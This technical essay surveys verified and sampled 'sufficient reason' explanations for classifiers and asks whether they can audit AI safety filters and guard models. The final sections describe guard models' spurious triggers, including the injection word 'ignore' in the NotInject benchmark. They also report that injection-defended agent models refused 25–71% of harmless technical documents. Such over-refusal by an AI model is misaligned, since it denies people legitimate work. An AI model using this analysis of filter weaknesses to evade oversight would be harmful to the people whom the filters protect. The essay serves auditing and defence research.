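To keep reasons short, VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first. It finds these by changing one pixel at a time and recording how much the network's confidence falls. With a random order, the reasons for digits grew from 181 to 294 pixels.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which orders the pixels in a way that better suits the later checks. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary by ε on its own and calculates a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It then checks the pixels with the highest bounds first, since they are the least likely to matter.

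A good order puts most of the unnecessary features at the beginning, so checking them one at a time is wasteful. VeriX+ tries to free half of the features with a single check. If the check succeeds, it moves on to the other half, and if it fails, it divides the first half again. The result is the same as with one check per feature in the same order. The method needs only two checks if no feature matters, but if all of them matter, it needs more checks than the plain algorithm, though fewer than twice as many. Compared with VeriX, VeriX+ made explanations for traffic signs 38% smaller and cut the time for digits by 90%.

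Part of VeriX+'s speed-up doesn't carry over to safety filters that only flag or pass text. For a digit classifier with ten classes, a check has to compare the predicted class with nine others, and VeriX+ saves time by starting with the most likely alternative. A flag-or-pass filter has only one alternative, so ordering the comparisons saves no time.

Bassan and Katz also use a form of binary search, and they reuse each counterexample. When a check fails, they set the freed pixels to their values in the counterexample and test whether changing one more pixel flips the verdict. These tests are fast, and each flip proves that another pixel belongs in the reason. Within an hour, their method decided the status of 40% more pixels than the plain deletion algorithm did.

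The experiments were unusually demanding in one respect, because pixels that weren't held fixed could take any value from black to white. Many runs reached the one-hour limit even though the networks had only 40 hidden neurons. By the time limit, the reasons found for digits were on average at most 1.61 times as long as the smallest possible ones.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to make the network smaller. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as several whose output is always close to 1. The smaller network returns a range for each score, and that range always contains the original network's score. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

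The method starts with 10% of the neurons. When it can't prove that a feature is unnecessary, it tests the reduced network's counterexample on the original network. If the original network's verdict also flips, the feature stays in the reason. If not, the merging caused the failure, so the method adds back another 10% of the neurons and repeats the check. In the worst case it ends up with the full network, so the final reason is as good as one from the deletion algorithm.

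Most features could be checked without the full network. On traffic signs, a check took about 2 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 16 seconds with 90%. Computing the complete explanation took 2.8 hours instead of 6.5. The method cut the time by 41% on digits and by 36% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Freeing many features with one certificate

Checking features one after another is slow even with these improvements. Checking them all at once on separate processors works for finding features that a reason must include, but not for finding features that it can leave out, because two features may be safe to free separately but not together. In the four-word filter from the first section, the text with "bomb", "make" and "how" scores 4. Freeing "bomb" alone leaves a score of at least 1, and freeing "make" alone leaves at least 2, so neither change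 affects the verdict. If both are free, the score can fall to −1, which changes the verdict.

A verifier that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't reveal how much of the margin each word uses up. *FAME* gets this information from linear relaxation. For a filter with two verdicts, the relaxation gives an upper limit on how far the other verdict's score can rise above the original one's:

Φ(A) = b + the sum of c_j for all features j in A

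Here A is the set of features we want to free, b is the limit when every feature has its original value, and c_j is the most that feature j can add by varying within its range. If Φ(A) is 0 or less, we can free the whole set at once. This is essentially the sorting method for linear filters from the previous section, with −b as the margin and c_j as the amount of margin used by freeing feature j.

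With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin, and finding the largest set becomes NP-hard. FAME then uses a greedy rule. In a single round, this rule came within nine features of the best answer on average and took about a tenth of the time.

The weakness of this certificate is that the linear bounds must hold for the whole region in which features may vary. If all pixels vary at once, the bounds may be so loose that b is already positive, and FAME can't free anything. FAME therefore computes the bounds for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of pixels differ from the original at once. After freeing a first batch, it recomputes the bounds and looks for another.

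The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks.

| Network | VeriX+: features in the reason | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: features in the reason | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7.4 |

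In the last row, FAME is 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and its reasons are slightly shorter. FAME proves that they are sufficient but not that they are minimal. Proving minimality with a final run of VeriX+ raises the time from 7.4 to 138 seconds, so most of the speed comes from leaving out that proof. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's reasons are longer than those of VeriX+. All four networks are tiny. The convolutional traffic-sign network ends in a 20-neuron layer and an output layer, which together have about 4,100 weights.

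The team also tried a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with five convolutional layers and two linear ones. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful GPU, while the team's full pipeline freed 241. The reasons therefore contained more than half of each image on average. The network's developers had also trained it to withstand the kind of small change that the proofs cover, which makes verification easier but isn't how companies normally train guard models.

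### What to do when the verifier runs out of time

On large networks, a verifier often reaches its time limit before it can determine whether a feature can flip the verdict. VeriX then includes the feature in the reason, where it looks the same as one that really can flip the verdict. De Palma and colleagues instead sort features into those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier found a counterexample, and those whose status is unknown.

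They also let the unknown features vary in all later checks, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. In their nine-feature example, one feature is irrelevant under the old definition, but checking under the new one turns up a counterexample that involves it. The complete reason can get longer, but the reader can see which part of it is based on an actual flip of the verdict.

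Their algorithm, FaVeX, switches between checking features in batches and one at a time, depending on what has worked so far, and reuses the case splits from earlier checks. It can find counterexamples for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. For one image of a digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard reason covers so much of the image that De Palma and colleagues call it "too large to be meaningful". The features with counterexamples are only a small part of that reason, and they indicate how the digit could turn into another one.

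### Small changes to pixels are not changes of words

All these teams except Bassan and Katz limited how much a free pixel could change. FAME used an ε of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, where 1 is the full range from black to white. For the ResNet, ε was about 0.008, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used values as low as 0.001 on CIFAR-10. A person would hardly notice such changes. A pixel outside the reason can get slightly lighter or darker without affecting the verdict, but the proof doesn't cover a change from black to white.

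The length of a reason also depends heavily on ε. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average reason for a digit from 59 pixels to 219. By contrast, VeriX could free every pixel of one image when ε was 1%, so the empty set was a sufficient reason, which is correct but uninformative.

Replacing a word is usually a much bigger change than making a pixel slightly darker. A region small enough for an easy proof may contain no other word, so the reason may be empty. When La Malfa and colleagues used unlimited regions, the reason was in most cases the entire text.

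An auditor could avoid word vectors by giving each token one yes-or-no input for every word in the vocabulary. *FAME* mentions this kind of encoding for discrete features. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a 512-token text would have more than 15 million inputs. The bounds would also have to cover mixtures of words, such as half "bomb" and half "cake".

The only experiment on text in these studies is by Bassan and colleagues, who applied their method to the small medical-question classifier from Casadio and colleagues' work. Each explanation took 0.66 seconds, only slightly less than the 0.71 seconds of the standard method. The explanations contained about 7 features on average, but these features are coordinates of a sentence vector, not words.

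### What makes transformers harder to verify

The image networks above mostly multiply activations by fixed weights and apply a simple function such as ReLU. Transformers also multiply activations by each other. An attention layer compares two tokens by multiplying their vectors, and the result determines how much information passes from one token to the other. When an auditor lets a word vary, both factors may vary, and linear bounds are looser for a product of two varying numbers than for a weighted sum.

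The model then passes these comparisons through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token combines the values of two others with weights a and 1 − a, where a lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and both values are 1. The weighted sum is always 1, but a verifier that treats the two weights as separate intervals can only bound it between 0.4 and 1.6. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

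Softmax is also hard for exact solvers to handle. Wu and colleagues note that if a network ends in a softmax, the verifier has to work with the scores before it to keep the problem decidable. This doesn't affect the verdict, because the class with the highest score stays the same. But every attention layer in a transformer contains a softmax, and later layers depend on its exact output, so a verifier can't skip it.

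A third difficulty is normalization. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's vector, typically by dividing it by a measure of the spread of its values. That measure changes when a word is free to vary, and if it can come close to zero, the rescaled values can vary over a very wide range.

Researchers have developed linear bounds for all of these operations and used them to certify small transformers against changes to one or two words. A sufficiency check must cover many more changes, because most of the text may be free towards the end of the deletion algorithm. Each free word can also affect, through attention, the vectors of many other tokens, including those of the words the auditor has fixed.

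All of this comes on top of the ordinary layers that transformers share with the image networks, which are already hard to verify.

### A rough estimate for a small guard model

A text filter with the dimensions of the standard BERT model has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 768 coordinates per token. It is about the size of the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 and less than a hundredth of the size of Llama Guard 4. The following figures are estimates for this filter on a text of 512 tokens.

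| | Image experiments above | Text filter (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers | 3,072 for a colour image | 512 × 768 = 393,216 |
| Features to keep or free | 1,024 pixels | 512 tokens |
| Neurons in ordinary layers | about 230,000 in the largest network | 12 × 3,072 × 512 ≈ 19 million |
| Attention weights | none | 12 × 12 × 512 × 512 ≈ 38 million |

The number of checks is not the main obstacle. An auditor would free all 768 coordinates of a token together, as researchers do with the three colour values of a pixel, so the deletion algorithm needs at most 512 checks, one per token. With VeriX's limit of 300 seconds per check, that would take at most 43 hours, which might be acceptable for a few important verdicts. Binary search could greatly reduce that time if most of the words are irrelevant.

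However, the verifier would probably not resolve many of these checks within 300 seconds. The filter has 128 times as many input numbers as a colour image in these experiments and about 80 times as many ordinary neurons as the largest network, not counting attention. On the much smaller ResNet, exact methods failed, and a single round of linear bounds freed almost no inputs. If every check on the text filter were inconclusive, the algorithm would run for 43 hours and return all 512 tokens, which is a valid sufficient reason but no smaller than the input the auditor started with.

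Faster computers alone won't close this gap, because the number of cases an exact solver must check can double with every uncertain neuron. Tighter bounds for attention would help more, as would guard models trained to be easy to verify. An auditor could also verify only the model's last layer, but the proof would then cover that layer's inputs rather than the words in the text.

### Would anyone read a reason with hundreds of features?

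The size of a 322-pixel reason is less of a problem because people can view it as a picture. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 93% of the pixels in the reasons for traffic signs lay on the sign itself, compared with 60% for Anchors. A viewer can quickly see whether a network relies on the sign or on the trees behind it. VeriX's reasons for digits include dark background pixels, because a "2" with extra white strokes might be a "3". These pixels provide the same kind of information as the absence of "game" in the four-word filter.

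A list of 300 words has no such shape, so it would hardly help an auditor more than the prompt itself.

When a reason is long, the words it leaves out are more useful to an auditor than the words it contains. If a proof shows that the reason can leave out a person's name and a city's name, the auditor knows that no allowed replacement of those names can change the verdict while the words in the reason stay the same. This holds even if the reason is far from minimal. The length of a reason can also help to detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data, as Wu and colleagues found.

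Bassan and Katz suggest grouping features into bundles and keeping or freeing each bundle as a whole. They divided images of digits and clothes into segments, and all their runs then finished within the hour. The reasons covered more pixels than before but were easier to understand. The features in the chosen bundles still form a sufficient reason, so the guarantee remains.

For a text filter, the bundles could be sentences, or they could be the system prompt, the user's message and each attached document. A prompt with 25 sentences needs at most 25 checks, and an auditor can read a reason like "sentences 3 and 11 force the flag". This doesn't identify which word in sentence 3 the filter reacts to, but the auditor could then keep sentence 11 fixed and free the words of sentence 3 one by one. Each check would still require a verifier that can handle the whole guard model.

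## What is guaranteed when sufficiency is sampled, not proved?

No verifier can yet handle a guard model of the usual size, but anyone with access to the model can run it on many texts. An auditor can keep some words of a flagged text, replace the others at random a few hundred times, and count how often the filter still flags the result. The count gives a good estimate of how often a random replacement changes the verdict. The auditor can't rule out a rare replacement that changes it without trying every replacement or already knowing enough about the filter's structure.

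### Anchors: words that usually preserve the verdict

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the tool of that name. An anchor is a set of words A with high precision:

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x),

where f is the filter, x is the original text and z is a random text that still contains the words in A. Ribeiro and colleagues usually require a precision of at least 95%.

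In their example, a neural network classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is {not, bad}. To test the anchor, the tool replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words with similar meanings more often. The new texts are therefore fairly natural and have the same length as the original.

The basic search builds an anchor one word at a time:

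1. Start with no words.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one more word from the text.
3. Run the filter on random texts for each candidate until it is clear which one has the highest precision.
4. Keep that candidate. Stop if its precision is almost certainly above the target, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 3 saves queries by focusing on the candidates that might be best. In each round, it tests one more text for the candidate with the best results so far and one for the other candidate that could still plausibly beat it. A fuller version of the search explores several sets at once and prefers anchors that apply to more texts.

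Sampling guarantees that prec(A) ≥ τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where τ is the required precision and δ is the risk that the random texts were unrepresentative. If τ is 95%, up to one replacement in twenty may change the verdict even when the sample is representative. The guarantee covers only the kind of text that the tool generates, so it doesn't apply to texts with an extra word. The anchor may also be longer than necessary, because the search for short anchors is a heuristic without provable guarantees, as *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) points out.

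Anchors can still help people understand a model. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants who saw anchors predicted a model's behavior on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than those who saw linear explanations.

### Sufficient Input Subsets: masking as much as possible

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace every left-out word with one uninformative value, usually the average of that feature in the data. Their method requires the filter's score as well as its verdict, and works backward from the whole text:

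1. Mask the word that lowers the score least. Repeat this until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words are a "sufficient input subset".
3. Mask those words for good and search the rest of the text for another subset. Stop when the remaining words no longer reach the threshold.

For example, the four-word filter flags a text if −2 + 3(bomb) + 2(make) + 1(how) − 2(game) exceeds 0, where a masked word counts as absent. On the text with "bomb", "make" and "how", the method masks "how", then "make", then "bomb". Restoring "bomb" brings the score to 1, so {bomb} is the first subset. The remaining words, "make" and "how", also score 1 together, and neither is enough alone, so {make, how} is the second subset. From one run, the auditor learns that the filter would have flagged this text even without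 "bomb".

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any one more word of a resulting subset takes the score below the threshold, and that masking all the subsets together changes the decision. As with any result obtained by masking, neither guarantee covers texts in which other words replace the masked ones.

The method returns nothing if the fully masked text already gets the decision being explained. A safety filter will normally pass a text with no information in it, so an auditor can use the method to explain flags but not passes.

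For a text of 400 tokens, step 1 runs the filter 400 + 399 + … + 1 = 80,200 times. That is a lot for a large guard model, but the runs within each round are independent, so a GPU can process many of them at once.

### Counting exceptions exactly

Sampling is unnecessary if the filter is simple enough for a program to count the exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a δ-relevant set (the kind Wäldchen and colleagues studied) that contains no smaller δ-relevant set.

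In a decision tree, the program counts how many inputs follow each path. In one example with three features, two together guarantee the verdict, but one of those two alone preserves it for 15 of the 16 inputs that share its value. If the auditor requires only 93%, the explanation shrinks from two features to one. The count is exact, but it treats all combinations of values as equally likely, which is rarely true of real inputs. An auditor can apply the same definition to a neural filter, but has to estimate the share of inputs that keep the verdict by sampling.

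Allowing exceptions also makes minimality harder to check. As with masking, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, so one pass of the deletion algorithm may return a set with an unnecessary feature. An auditor should therefore repeat the pass until it frees no more features. Even then, freeing two features at once might work where freeing either one alone fails, though Izza and colleagues found that this is rare in practice.

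### Reasons that hold throughout a dataset

An auditor who has only a log of past decisions can look for reasons that no entry contradicts. Cooper and Amgoud proposed such reasons, and *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives a faster way to find them. For each logged input with the other verdict, the program lists the features on which that input differs from the one being explained. A set of features is sufficient over the dataset if it includes at least one feature from every list. For m logged inputs with n features, finding a minimal set takes time proportional to mn, compared with mn² for the earlier method.

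Suppose the log for the four-word filter has two passing texts, one with only "how" and one with "make" and "game". They differ from the flagged text about bombs on {bomb, make} and {bomb, how, game}. "Bomb" is in both sets, so {bomb} is a sufficient reason over this log. Then someone sends a text with "bomb", "how" and "game", which also passes. It differs from the flagged text on {make, game}, so {bomb} is no longer sufficient. Marques-Silva and colleagues call these reasons optimistic, because new data can force an auditor to add features to a reason but never to remove any.

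The tests of the method covered 30 tables with up to 250 columns and between 1,000 and more than a million rows. Listing all the contrastive explanations took more than 250 seconds on only seven of them, but the slowest took almost nine hours. Computing one minimal reason from such a list took at most 71 seconds.

This approach suits a gate that logs structured requests much better than one that handles free text, which the team left to future work. For example, if a flagged prompt contains a surname that appears in no passing prompt, the surname alone is a valid and minimal reason over the log, even if the filter ignores names.

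### Training a filter to mark its own reasons

Searching for a reason after each decision is slow, so Bassan and colleagues train the model to supply one. In their method, sufficient subset training, a network has a second output that gives each token a number between 0 and 1. The tokens with at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network processes each text twice, first in full and then with the other tokens replaced. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

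L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

- **L_pred**, the prediction loss, is high when the network's answer for the full text is wrong.
- **L_faith**, the faithfulness loss, is high when the answer changes after the replacement.
- **L_card**, the cardinality loss, is the sum of the numbers given to the tokens, so it is high when the reason is long.

The network could satisfy the faithfulness loss by marking the entire text, and the cardinality loss by marking nothing. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between the two losses.

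The table compares BERT models trained this way with two search methods applied to normally trained models. In the test, BERT's mask token replaces every word outside the reason.

| Method | Film reviews: words in the reason | Film reviews: verdict preserved | Sentence pairs: words in the reason | Sentence pairs: verdict preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 23% | 98% | 13% | 49% |
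| Sufficient subset training | 29% | 98% | 39% | 96% |

The trained models took about a thousandth of a second per explanation, while the two search methods averaged between 15 and 95 seconds. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on film reviews and 0.3 on sentence pairs. When Bassan and colleagues trained with random replacement tokens instead, accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.6 points, respectively.

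On film reviews, Sufficient Input Subsets did as well as the new method and gave shorter reasons, so the new method's main advantage there is speed. Sufficient Input Subsets did poorly on sentence pairs, which is odd because its search should return only sets that preserve the score under masking. The search and the test probably used different settings.

The 98% is a measurement on masked test texts, not a proof. For images, the team also trained with replacements from an attack that searches for the most harmful change. A harmful change may still exist even if the attack doesn't find one.

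The owner of a safety filter would have to retrain it to use this method, with about twice the usual computation. If an auditor retrained a copy instead, the explanations would apply to the copy, not the filter in use.

### How many samples are enough?

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use standard statistics in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* to calculate how many samples are needed to support a given claim. The same calculations apply to any kind of replacement that an auditor can draw at random.

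Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of replacements that preserve the verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share in N independent samples differs from the true share by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, so the auditor needs ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8 samples, which rounds up to 738.

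Fewer samples are enough if none of them changes the verdict. If more than a share ε of all replacements changed it, the chance that N samples would all preserve it is less than (1 − ε)^N. This is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the result is 298.1, so if none of 299 sampled replacements changes the verdict, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all replacements would. A single change among the 299 would invalidate this claim.

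| ε | Samples to estimate the share to within ε | Clean samples to show that at most a share ε changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

(All figures are for 95% confidence.)

These numbers don't depend on the length of the text or the size of the filter. An auditor needs 299 clean samples for a guard model with billions of parameters, just as for the four-word filter.

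The number of samples needed depends on how many claims the auditor makes. The deletion algorithm performs 400 checks on a 400-token prompt, and if each has a 5% risk of error, up to 20 could go wrong on average. To keep the total risk at 5%, each check can have a risk of only 0.05/400. Each check then needs 895 clean samples, for a total of 358,000 runs of the filter. Finding a promising set of words with rough checks, then testing the final set once on 299 new samples, takes far fewer runs. That test supports the claim that the words are usually sufficient, but not that the set is minimal.

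### Which words does a stability certificate cover?

Jin and colleagues apply these formulas to texts in which they mask every token outside the explanation, then restore up to r of the masked tokens at random. The stability rate is the probability that restoring these tokens leaves the verdict unchanged. If it is 1, no combination of up to r restored tokens changes the verdict, and the explanation is "hard stable".

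The certificate doesn't cover words that the original text lacks. For a text with "bomb", "make" and "how", the explanation {bomb} is hard stable for every r, because the four-word filter flags "bomb" alone and restoring "make", "how" or both only raises the score. Every sample will therefore be clean, however many are drawn. But adding "game" would get the text past the filter, and the test never adds it.

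The language experiments used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on six sets of Twitter posts. Two of the tasks, detecting hate speech and offensive language, are close to what a small content filter does. Each explanation consisted of the 25% of tokens ranked highest by one of five methods, including a random ranking. Each estimate of the stability rate used 150 samples, enough for an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence. For images, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than the other methods, and random selection did worst. For RoBERTa, the differences between methods were less clear, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a high stability rate for a text explanation means the method has found the important words.

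An older method, MuS, gives a guarantee for every possible restoration, but it changes the filter. It creates many copies of the text, keeps each token in each copy with probability λ, and averages the model's outputs. Restoring one token affects only the share λ of copies that keep it, so it can change the average probability of any verdict by at most λ. If the leading verdict is ahead by g, restoring fewer than g/(2λ) tokens can't change which verdict leads. Since g is at most 1, the guarantee never extends beyond two tokens when λ = 0.25. A smaller λ extends it further but makes the filter less accurate, because each copy contains less of the text. The guarantee applies only to the averaged filter, so it is of little use for auditing a filter that runs without averaging.

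### Why random samples miss rare exceptions

Suppose a text has one free position and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, exactly one of which flips the verdict. The probability that 299 random draws include this token is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^299 ≈ 0.6%.

In more than 99% of audits, none of the samples would flip the verdict. The conclusion that at most 1% of tokens flip it would be correct, since the true share is 0.002%. But an attacker needs to find only one such token, and can then use it in every request.

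With one free position, the auditor can try all 50,000 tokens, but two free positions already allow 2.5 billion pairs. Choosing queries well can help find exceptions, but it can't prove that none exist. Suppose the auditor tries a million replacements and all of them preserve the verdict. Another filter could give the same answers on those texts but a different one on an untested text, and the auditor couldn't tell from the answers which filter they had. To prove sufficiency for an arbitrary filter, the auditor must therefore test every replacement or look inside the filter.

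This gap shows up when researchers check sampled explanations with a solver. La Malfa and colleagues found that most anchors for small text classifiers were not provably sufficient. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports a similar test on boosted trees. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was having no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the original dataset meets the same conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

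They then checked anchors for thousands of decisions on five tables of personal data, with 9 to 21 features each. They repaired failed anchors by running the deletion algorithm and freeing the features outside the anchor first, so that the anchor's own features were more likely to remain. They shortened anchors that were sufficient but too long.

| Data | Anchors with a counterexample | Average features in an anchor | Average features after correction |
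|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and argues that anchors should pass a solver's test. As with the text classifiers, an anchor that fails may still have met its 95% target, but an auditor can't treat it as a rule that the model always follows.

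The solver took about a second or less on average to check an anchor, so there is little reason to rely on sampling alone for filters made of boosted trees. For guard models, only sampling is currently practical.

### When a limited number of queries is enough

Queries can prove sufficiency if the auditor already knows that the filter has a simple structure. Suppose adding a word can never turn a flag into a pass. If the filter still flags a text after the auditor deletes all but certain words, it will flag every text that contains those words, so those words are sufficient. The deletion algorithm then needs one query per word. The four-word filter doesn't have this property, because adding "game" can turn a flag into a pass. The auditor has to learn of the property from the filter's design, since no practical number of queries could establish it.

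Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, need only the weaker assumption that short reasons exist. Their algorithm works for filters with yes-or-no features and accepts reasons that preserve the verdict for all but a small share ε of replacements. If reasons with at most k features exist, the number of queries grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the number of features. The reasons it returns can have more than k features, but their length depends only on k and ε. According to *Proofs as Explanations* (2025), the algorithm implicitly learns a decision tree that approximates the filter. The tests on an input's path through this tree explain its verdict.

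This result is surprisingly strong, given how hard it is to find small reasons in general. It is possible partly because the algorithm is allowed to fail on a small share of inputs and doesn't have to find the shortest reason.

The guarantee assumes that every feature is present or absent with equal probability, both in the replacements and in the inputs to explain. If the features are the words in a 10,000-word dictionary, a typical input would contain about 5,000 different words. Real prompts contain far fewer, and the algorithm could fail on all of them without violating the guarantee. The result is more relevant to gates with a few structured fields, especially since GlassGate's reasons never contain more than six fields. But an auditor can usually explain such a gate exactly.

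### What access does an auditor need?

Owners may not want to reveal a filter's weights, which can contain sensitive information. The auditor's access limits which claims they can check.

| What the auditor can see | What they can learn about a claimed reason |
|---|---|
| A log of texts and verdicts | Whether any logged text contradicts it |
| Verdicts on texts of their choice | How often random replacements change the verdict, and any counterexamples they find |
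| Scores on texts of their choice | The same, with a better idea of where to look for counterexamples |
| The filter's rules or weights | A proof or a counterexample, if a solver can handle the filter |

Anchors and the stability certificate require only verdicts, but Sufficient Input Subsets requires scores.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) note in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that checking sufficiency against a log takes time proportional to the size of the log, whatever the filter.

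### Checking explanations that the owner supplies

An owner might give the auditor only decisions and explanations, with no chance to ask about other texts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this situation in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. In their model, each explanation is a simple classifier that should agree with the real one in a region around the input, and the auditor needs other inputs from that region to check whether it does. They prove that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large but takes far too much data when they are small. They conclude that when data has many features, the regions are often so small that auditing is impossible in practice.

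Their theorems don't directly concern sufficient reasons, but an auditor would face the same difficulty. A sufficient reason applies to every text that contains its words. If one prompt in a thousand contains them, a log of 100,000 prompts has about 100 relevant entries. If all of these have the same verdict, the auditor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 3% of prompts with those words. If only one prompt in a million contains the words, the log probably has no relevant entry except the text in question, and the auditor learns nothing. An auditor allowed to query the filter could write and test hundreds of matching texts in either case.

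Owners can also make honest mistakes, such as using an explanation program that has a bug or translates the filter incorrectly for the solver. Some solvers can output a proof of their answer, which an auditor could check with a separate program instead of trusting the owner's solver. The auditor would still have to confirm that the formula in the proof describes the deployed filter, which requires access to the filter's rules or weights.

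Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg warn that an explanation can match the classifier closely in its region and still mislead in some other way. A filter's owner can do this by choosing which sufficient reason to report. For the text about bombs, the owner of the four-word filter could truthfully report {bomb, make} and omit {make, how, no game}, which also applies to recipes for bread. An auditor with query access can look for the omitted reason by removing "bomb" and checking whether the filter still flags the text.

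## Can they reveal words that trigger a filter for the wrong reason?

A minimal sufficient reason reveals a spurious trigger when it consists only of harmless words, because the filter then flags every text that contains them. But the same flag can have several such reasons, and an auditor who sees only one may miss the trigger. For single-word triggers, testing the filter with a word list often works just as well.

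### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject for filters that detect prompt injections. They looked for words that rank much higher in injections than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 words. The researchers then used a language model to write 339 harmless sentences and checked them by hand. A third of the sentences contain one of the listed words, a third contain two and a third contain three.

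All four open injection filters in the comparison classified fewer than 60% of the NotInject sentences correctly. One of them flagged "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. The commercial LakeraGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did much better on NotInject but were worse at detecting real attacks. A filter that passes everything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score means little without the share of attacks that the filter misses.

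*Safety Reconstructed* ran NotInject on more recent guard models in 2026. The table shows how many of the harmless sentences each one flagged.

| Guard model | One suspicious word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
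| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 113 sentences, so Granite's errors rise from 2 to 12. These figures are far better than those from 2024, but they don't show that injection filters have improved. The models in the table screen for harmful content in general, and words like "ignore" are more typical of injections.

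Filters flag harmless prompts more often when they contain words typical of harmful requests. *Safety Reconstructed* also tested filters on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The smallest Granite model flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23% and Llama Guard 4 only 7%.

A high error rate on such prompts doesn't prove that the suspicious words caused the errors. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put words from NotInject into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, including travel and film assistants. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged every such request to four of them. But it also flagged every attack, so it might flag any request to these assistants, even without the suspicious words.

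A better test changes one part of the input and keeps the rest the same. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then an unsafe one. The guard models were supposed to judge only the answer, but Qwen3Guard flagged the same answers 42 percentage points more often after an unsafe question, and WildGuard 31 points more often. The words that caused these extra flags were in the question.

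### How training creates spurious triggers

Suppose "ignore" appears in 30% of the attacks in a training set and in 1% of the harmless prompts. A filter that flags prompts containing the word will be right about most of them, so training reinforces this behavior. The training objective doesn't require the filter to learn what makes an attack harmful if the word alone predicts the label well enough.

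In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested language models on 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation with phrases like "override timeout settings". The original Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of them. After training with either of two common defences against prompt injection, the models refused between 25% and 71%.

These models carry out tasks themselves, so they aren't separate safety filters. Some also refused almost half of a set of ordinary tasks before reading any outside content, so suspicious words can't explain all of their refusals. The contrast with the original models still shows that the training caused the problem.

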